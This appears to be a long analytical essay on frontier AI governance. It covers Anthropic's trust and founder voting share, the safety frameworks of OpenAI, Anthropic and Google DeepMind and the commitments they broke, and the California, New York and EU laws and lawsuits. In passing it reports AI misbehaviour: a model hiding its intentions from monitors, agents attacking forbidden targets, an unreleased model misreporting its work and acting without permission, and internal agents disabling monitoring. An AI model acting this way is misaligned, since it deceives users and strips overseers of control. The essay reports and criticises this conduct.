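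For this role, employees have the advantage of understanding the models better than any investor, and many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But they also work for the founders and own shares that might lose value if the trust refused to give way. At OpenAI, nine in ten employees took the chief executive's side against the board. Anthropic's staff might well split in a dispute over a delayed release, which would be the safest outcome for the trust.

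The public has no part in this arrangement. Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity, whereas Anthropic's lawyers wrote that its trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. If the trustees stopped doing their job, it would be up to the company they are supposed to check, or its investors, to take them to court.

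### After the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Five founders would have to stop being members first, which could take decades because some are still young.

After that, public shareholders would have the whole general vote, but the trust and staggered board elections would stand in the way of their taking control. The trust would still choose its four directors, and with the founders gone, there would be no one to lead the employees against it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, with only one group up for election each year.

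The staggered terms matter most if the trust is also gone. Shareholders would then elect all seven directors, but only two or three each year, so a hostile investor would normally have to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. That would give the board some time to resist a takeover. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered terms because they also protect bad directors.

According to the Reuters report, Anthropic's charter would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Courts enforce those provisions leniently, so they would be weak protection against an owner who cared only about profit.

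### Protection for the mission, or power for a few

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted the founders' share to insulate them from outside shareholders. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record gives this claim some support. They left OpenAI to start a company that would take safety more seriously, and they refused the Pentagon's terms when agreeing would have been easier. Directors of an ordinary listed company might have lost their seats for refusing those terms.

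The opposite view is that seven people, all of whom stand to gain money or reputation if Anthropic succeeds, now have control over it that no outsider can reduce. Popular AI points out that their judgement on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. We can't predict from their record how they will behave when the sums are ten times larger or when they have come to distrust one another. Shareholders who thought Anthropic was becoming reckless would have no more power to change its course than those who thought it was too slow.

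Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, objects to the trust's side of the arrangement. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a Wall Street Journal article from July, Fried (2026) argues that "mission" directors who answer to no investor control both companies and may sacrifice profits for humanity. He knows of only one other company that has tried this, Ben & Jerry's, and he calls the result a "spectacular failure".

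The founders of Ben & Jerry's sold the ice cream maker to Unilever in 2000 on condition that independent directors would guard its social mission and brand. Unilever couldn't remove those directors, who chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. The independent directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024 over what they could say about the war in Gaza. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025 and said the company had lost its independence.

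Fried reads this as a warning to investors, and Unilever did face years of lawsuits and bad publicity, but it is at least as much a warning to people who care about a company's mission. Unilever owned the business and appointed its chief executive, so it bypassed the independent directors when the dispute mattered enough. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it appoints most of the company's board, Anthropic has no parent company, and the founders who choose the other directors wrote the mission. A dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's is therefore less likely between Anthropic and its investors, who have no way to win it, than between the trust and the founders.

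Investors don't seem frightened, judging by the first day's trading. Weak voting rights don't usually put them off either. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. That doesn't prove founder control makes companies better, because the strongest companies are the ones that can insist on it.

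Fried's complaint about accountability is harder to answer. Trustees who choose their own successors could become complacent or eccentric, and outsiders couldn't vote them out. The failsafe is the remedy for that, but founders who had tired of a strict trust could also use it to get rid of the trust. Anthropic can't make it easier to remove trustees who are wrong without also weakening the position of trustees who are right, because the same people would decide which they are.

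Frazier calls the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. He adds that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might make people doubt the trustees' independence. His description is fair, and the arrangement is also a gamble on the founders. As far as outsiders know, the trust has not removed a director or forced a delay, whereas the chair of OpenAI's committee has testified to asking for two delays.

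Anthropic could make its safeguards more likely to work without giving up any of its stated goals. Its charter could require a vote of the full board before the company releases its most dangerous models, with a tie meaning no release. It could also set a deadline for filling empty board seats. If it hasn't already published the trust agreement, it could do so and lose only the ability to change the terms without outsiders noticing.

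## Published safety policies and whether companies have kept them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets out how the company decides which models are dangerous. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks.

### How a framework works

A framework links a dangerous ability to a test, a threshold, a set of protections and a person who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose these because each could cause "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

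Cyberattack ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

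Under its own policy, OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until it has protections against misuse. A model rated Critical also needs protections during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those protections are.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask experts for a deeper study. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms, but has the final say and can decide without them.

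OpenAI's models improved quickly on these tests. In a hacking contest where the player must break into a system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and a successor scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

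The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with that release. It argued that a High model needed protections against the model itself misbehaving during wide use inside the company, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The framework's wording partly supports each side. It lists the protections without conditions, but it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

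### What happened when a model reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, continued the rest, and had other AI systems monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

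The evidence grew stronger over the next few weeks. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known security flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a trial led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

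OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain complains that this left the company improvising its protections "at the moment of need". It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development. OpenAI could argue that its August announcements specified the protections, so work that met them could continue. But those announcements mostly named kinds of protection, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model files, without setting a published standard for how well each had to work. While a finished product was waiting, OpenAI wrote the missing rules and judged whether it had met them, all within four weeks.

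The framework still had some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of this caution was a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than the framework.

It is also unclear how much safety OpenAI's standard requires. Protections must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued in 2025 that nobody could tell what level of assurance would suffice. For example, in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was also better than Sol at hiding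 its intentions from monitors when testers told it to try. Reasonable people could read the framework correctly and still disagree about whether the first result outweighs the second.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI goes further and says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. That would cover models long before release, which is when the July agents did their damage. OpenAI says that matching the rigour of aviation's safety arguments is an aspiration.

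### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, worked much like OpenAI's. It tied the promise to pause to a series of increasing AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The 2024 and 2025 versions had no separate threshold for cyberattack ability, which Anthropic listed as something to investigate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has relied more on explanation than on fixed triggers since version 3.0 in February 2026. It has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviewers for those reports. The roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. In a risk report, the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, and readers can look for weaknesses in the argument. This approach suits dangers that have no clear threshold,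 and outsiders learn more from a good report than from a rating of "High" alone. But a reader who finds the argument weak can't point to a rule that obliges Anthropic to stop.

Google DeepMind kept thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. It also sets an alarm that goes off before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alarm for cyberattacks without reaching the level itself, a sign that a model released within months might reach it. Such an alarm gives a company time to prepare protections, and OpenAI could have used that time before Astra.

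All three companies have left themselves room to relax their rules if others don't follow similar ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and its current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

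OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI tells its advisory group to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether OpenAI's protections are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make an OpenAI release look more acceptable even if OpenAI never uses the clause that requires a public admission.

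### A record of promises

Companies have also made promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the next February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

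OpenAI reported on its own progress in October 2023 and again just before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the first report. Companies choose what goes into such reports, so the record below also draws on outside sources, including Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026).

| Promise | What followed | Result |
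|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Google and others tell the White House they will report publicly on significant new models | April 2025: Fortune finds no safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks after launch; Google publishes a short one a week later | Late |
| July 2023: OpenAI announces 20% of the computing power it has secured for research on aligning superintelligent AI | May 2024: Fortune reports that the team never got it; OpenAI breaks up the team | Apparently broken |
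| September 2023: Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections for models that could help make biological weapons | May 2025: Anthropic applies them to Claude Opus 4, because it can't rule out that they are needed | Kept |
| September 2023: Anthropic's policy requires a pause if protections aren't ready (GovAI) | February 2026: Anthropic removes the requirement (Shapero) | Withdrawn |
| May 2024: xAI and others promise in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 | February 2025: xAI publishes a draft and promises a final version within three months; it appears in August | Late |
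| April 2025: OpenAI expects to update its framework before any model is Critical | September 2026: Astra is Critical and the framework is unchanged (Not For Private Gain) | Missed |

The 20 per cent promise was the easiest to break without the public noticing. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That could have meant a fifth of those machines for the whole period, or a fifth of their total output, delivered mostly at the end. OpenAI published no regular figures on how much the team had received, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked to a journalist. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had been "struggling for compute".

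Google said in its defence that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version and that a full report would follow. Anyone could use the model in the meantime, so the label did little to reduce the risk. xAI was slower, publishing its safety report for Grok 4 six weeks after launching the model on 9 July 2025.

Anthropic narrowed even the promise it kept. Its policy required it to protect a model like Claude Opus 4 from theft. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced those protections, Anthropic changed the policy so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, because defending against a skilled and trusted employee is very hard. But because Anthropic made it a week before the rule applied, it looks as if the company lowered the requirement to what it could meet.

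### Is OpenAI's second framework weaker?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. Most importantly, the new policy's highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the first policy, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, the company promises only that it won't deploy the model. The new policy also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, which would leave out most of what went wrong in July.

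The group's complaint about outside testers is less convincing, because neither the old policy nor the new one would force OpenAI to give them access. OpenAI writes in the new policy that it "may" seek their help, and its older promise to work with them applied only when it thought a release needed deeper testing and when testing was "available and feasible".

In other ways the new policy is broader. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the older framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers loss of control and the manipulation of public opinion. The older framework does not track manipulation as a category, because OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025.

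OpenAI's answer to the critics is that the older framework "remains the foundation" for handling the worst risks, as OpenAI (2026) wrote when it announced the newer one. That is a fair reply as long as the company follows both. But California's penalties apply to the newer framework, so the older one, which contains OpenAI's strongest promise, to halt, is easier to ignore. OpenAI can also change the newer framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

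### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

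Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe.

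This is the best example so far of a developer giving up something valuable for safety. The model was nearly ready, and many customers might have tolerated its faults. OpenAI could probably have released it without anyone proving a breach, because its framework treats deception as evidence against a model's safety but sets no numerical limit. The decision therefore depended on people inside the company taking a vague standard seriously, and a different chief executive could have launched the model despite the same test results.

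It is hard to say how much OpenAI lost through the decision. It planned to work on safer and more capable successors, so it may have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### What the compliance scores measure

Several groups have tried to grade the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, based on what the companies had made public. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

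The researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published no description of it, while one that described mediocre security in detail might do well. The companies' low scores for theft protection are therefore weak evidence that models are easy to steal, though they are strong evidence that the public cannot find out. OpenAI's first place also does not show whether it kept its 20 per cent promise, which was not one of the eight scored.

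The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

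These grades reflect the experts' judgement of how safe a company ought to be, so they don't measure whether it kept its word. A developer could follow a weak policy perfectly and still get a D. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, signed it. Companies may therefore suspect the graders of marking harshly, but the institute publishes the evidence behind each grade, so anyone can check it.

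In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve safety policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from one another, but their policies would still contain only about half of what these researchers would expect of a dangerous industry.

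All three studies came out before Astra, when few models had come near the highest thresholds, so they can't show how companies behave once a promise becomes expensive to keep.

### Why companies rewrite their promises

Developers have a decent case for revising their policies. When they wrote the first frameworks, they were guessing about models that did not yet exist, and some guesses were bad. OpenAI, for example, used to judge its protections by repeating its ability tests on the protected model, and later called that approach flawed. Other rules turned out to be impossible to follow. In 2024 the research organisation RAND concluded that no developer could yet keep its models safe from the most capable states' best hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to provide such protection on its own would have to stop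 development permanently or break its promise.

More controversially, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by Shapero).

Whether that is right depends on two quantities. Call the danger that the company's own next model would add *a*, and the danger that the company removes by staying at the front, through its research and its influence on others, *b*. Carrying on is safer than pausing only if

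b > a

Suppose the new model adds a 2 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. By this argument, the company should continue if its presence at the front reduces that chance by 3 in 1,000, and stop if the reduction is only 1 in 1,000. Nobody can measure either figure, and the people who estimate them will become much richer if the reduction comes out larger. The argument also justifies continuing at any level of danger, as long as the company's rivals are worse.

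The argument against pausing is stronger for a long pause than a short one. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and scrapped a finished model in September, and it remained one of the leading developers. It might well have lost that position if it had paused for a year.

Critics reply that a policy was never a commitment if the company can rewrite it once it becomes restrictive. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and he asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic can answer that it always described the policy as open to revision, but its employees seem to have described it differently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls employees saying "on more than a dozen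 occasions" that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. The comparison fails because Anthropic could revise the policy itself, whereas Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied.

The critics are right about the pause promise. People joined Anthropic, and some outsiders defended it, because they believed it would stop if it had to, and the company benefited from that belief for more than two years. But the policies still had some value. GovAI notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, whose drafters might otherwise have had no working model to copy.

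A company could also promise that any change that loosens a rule takes effect only after six months, or never applies to a model already in training. This would let it correct mistakes but not escape a rule at the last minute. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have dropped an impossible requirement in February 2026, but it could not have narrowed its theft protections eight days before they applied. Anthropic has published every version of its policy with a log of changes, which helps outsiders notice a loosened rule but gives them no time to object before it takes effect.

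### "Pacing the Frontier" and promises that depend on rivals

If a company would give up too much by pausing alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to pause together. "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement of July 2026, was based on this idea. Its signers wanted the option to exist before anyone needed it, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Preparing early makes sense because developers can't invent a way to check on one another in the middle of a crisis.

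OpenAI has since adopted the phrase. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes pacing as joint action by developers combined with government measures that change their incentives and make them easier to monitor. The paper is about defending against cyberattacks, and OpenAI promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon".

Anthropic's policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry and only then turns to what Anthropic will do. The company believes that most of the protection against the worst dangers has to come from rules that bind everyone. It has retained a small promise of its own. TIME reported in February that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Those leaders decide whether both conditions are met, and a company in a close race can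 nearly always find a reason to think it isn't ahead.

Each developer may wait for the others to act first. Treaties often address this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified them, so that no country is bound alone. Each developer could similarly publish a pledge to halt a certain kind of training once named rivals had signed an identical pledge and accepted inspections. A company would give up almost nothing by signing first, and one that refused would have to explain why. Competition law might prevent such a pact, and the inspectors would need authority over all the companies, which no single developer can grant.

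## Laws, state attorneys general and the courts

Only governments can give inspectors that kind of authority. So far, American and European lawmakers have mostly gone no further than requiring developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

Such a law turns a voluntary promise into a duty, and it works even if no official knows how to make AI safe. A developer that ignores its safety framework now breaks the law in California, whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas in 2025 it risked bad publicity. But the company still decides what to promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project: "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

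### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain how they are addressing the risk of a catastrophe, while the vetoed bill would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent one.

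California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework on ten subjects, including outside testing, protection against theft and the dangers of using models internally. With each new model, they must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they found. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement covers even models that are never released, but the summaries are not made public.

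New York's RAISE Act starts a year later, on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after legislators rewrote it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York still differs from California in giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than 15 days, and in making them pay for a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules. That power may be more useful than the shorter deadline, because a regulator can update its rules much faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

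The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the duties on developers of these models.

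| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Main documents | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | Public summary of training data; under the code, a framework and model reports for the Commission |
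| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

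The two American laws define a serious incident so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. Three of the four kinds involve a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception. Nobody died in the July attack, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI and that a hacking test is not a test of deception, but OpenAI would have a reasonable answer to both points.

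A later case comes closer to the fourth kind. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, as Boone describes. The European code is broader, because it asks developers to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers could still dispute how far the code applies to a model its developer has not released.

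### Small fines and other reasons to obey

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, a figure Lévesque takes from its share filing. That is about $122 million a day. The maximum fines compare with it as follows:

- California, one violation: $1 million ÷ $33.2 billion = 0.003 per cent, or about 12 minutes of revenue
- New York, a repeated violation: $3 million ÷ $33.2 billion = 0.009 per cent, or about 36 minutes
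- European Union: 0.03 × $33.2 billion = $996 million, or about eight days

A European fine would depend on the previous financial year's turnover, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, it would be smaller than one based on current sales.

A penalty deters a breach only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If California's fine were the only penalty, it would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million, even if detection were certain. Anthropic would lose more than that by delaying for one day a product that brought in 1 per cent of its sales. A developer could commit several violations at once, but the maximum fine for a hundred of them would still be less than Anthropic's revenue for a day. The European fine is large enough to affect a launch decision if the Commission is willing to impose it.

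Delaware judges have held that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when that is profitable. The business judgment rule protects a board that breaks a mere promise, but not one that chooses to break the law and pay a $1 million fine. Since SB 53, a safety officer or company lawyer can therefore tell directors that they have no right to let the company ignore its safety framework. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would cost the company far more than most fines.

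For these reasons, I expect developers to meet clear, inexpensive duties, such as publishing a framework. Compliance is least certain where a rule is vague and following it would delay a valuable product.

### The first accusations under SB 53

California had an early chance to test SB 53 in February 2026, when the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied but called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI's defence depended on the model being unable to work alone for long periods, but the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but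 would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty seems to have followed.

If ambiguity is a good defence, companies have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. Courts usually interpret unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. SB 53 doesn't require courts to treat safety frameworks the same way, and it would be a stronger law if it did.

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, depends less on interpretation. OpenAI published a framework in May to comply with SB 53, and said in it that it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the company's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident in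 its compliance, and described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

That is a weak answer to a law that requires a developer to follow its published framework and summarise the results. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the public can't tell. Even if a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be 3 × 4 × $1 million, or $12 million.

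### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted first on the Hugging Face attack. He said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). At the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

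The title page of Bonta's complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and doesn't mention SB 53. The older laws suit the case well because the unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices and misleading the public, and the public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove a danger to the community. Bonta can therefore ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, which would matter more than a fine.

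The money at stake could also matter. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from those violations. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same laws on unfair and misleading business practices. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had made more than 240,000 misleading communications about a medical implant. Taking the profits from a violation would also reduce the incentive to commit it, which a capped fine can't do.

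Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but admitted to his office that there had been more than 80. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These claims are unproven. OpenAI told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office.

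If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which METR's inquiry did not cover. But the suit may discourage candour, because the California Attorney General uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that their researchers should write less down.

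Other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's responses to users, starting with Florida. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and selling a defective product. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If that succeeds, it could deter executives more than a large fine, because shareholders normally bear the cost of a company fine.

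### If OpenAI breaks its 2025 agreements

California and Delaware also have power over OpenAI through the agreements that allowed its restructuring. California's memorandum is a signed contract, so Bonta could ask a judge to enforce it. As supervisors of charities, he and Kathy Jennings of Delaware can also sue if the Foundation's directors misuse its assets or seriously neglect its mission, and ask a court to remove directors. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but a judge would be very reluctant to do that to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

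The agreements help the two offices find problems as well as punish them. They provide for regular meetings, advance notice of major changes, and experts whom the attorney general can hire at the nonprofit's expense. Not For Private Gain marked OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three commitments: putting the mission ahead of shareholders in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough staff, and having a majority of independent directors. The staffing commitment would probably be the easiest to enforce in court, because a judge can count employees. To prove a breach of the first commitment, the state would have to show what directors considered when they made a decision, and few directors would record in the minutes that they were worried about the share price.

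Both attorneys general are elected, and their states benefit from the companies they supervise. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions the state's attorney general won. Bonta's lawsuit shows that the state's interest in these companies hasn't stopped him from acting, but a successor might give more weight to the jobs and taxes.

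### Can anyone else hold a developer to its word?

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued for $150 billion, arguing that OpenAI and Sam Altman had betrayed its charitable mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, but no appeal court seems to have ruled by early December, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise.

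The ground for the verdict shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, from 2019 to 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have too little evidence of harm, but by the last step the time limit may have passed. Few donors could afford to sue anyway, and charity law normally leaves such cases to the attorney general.

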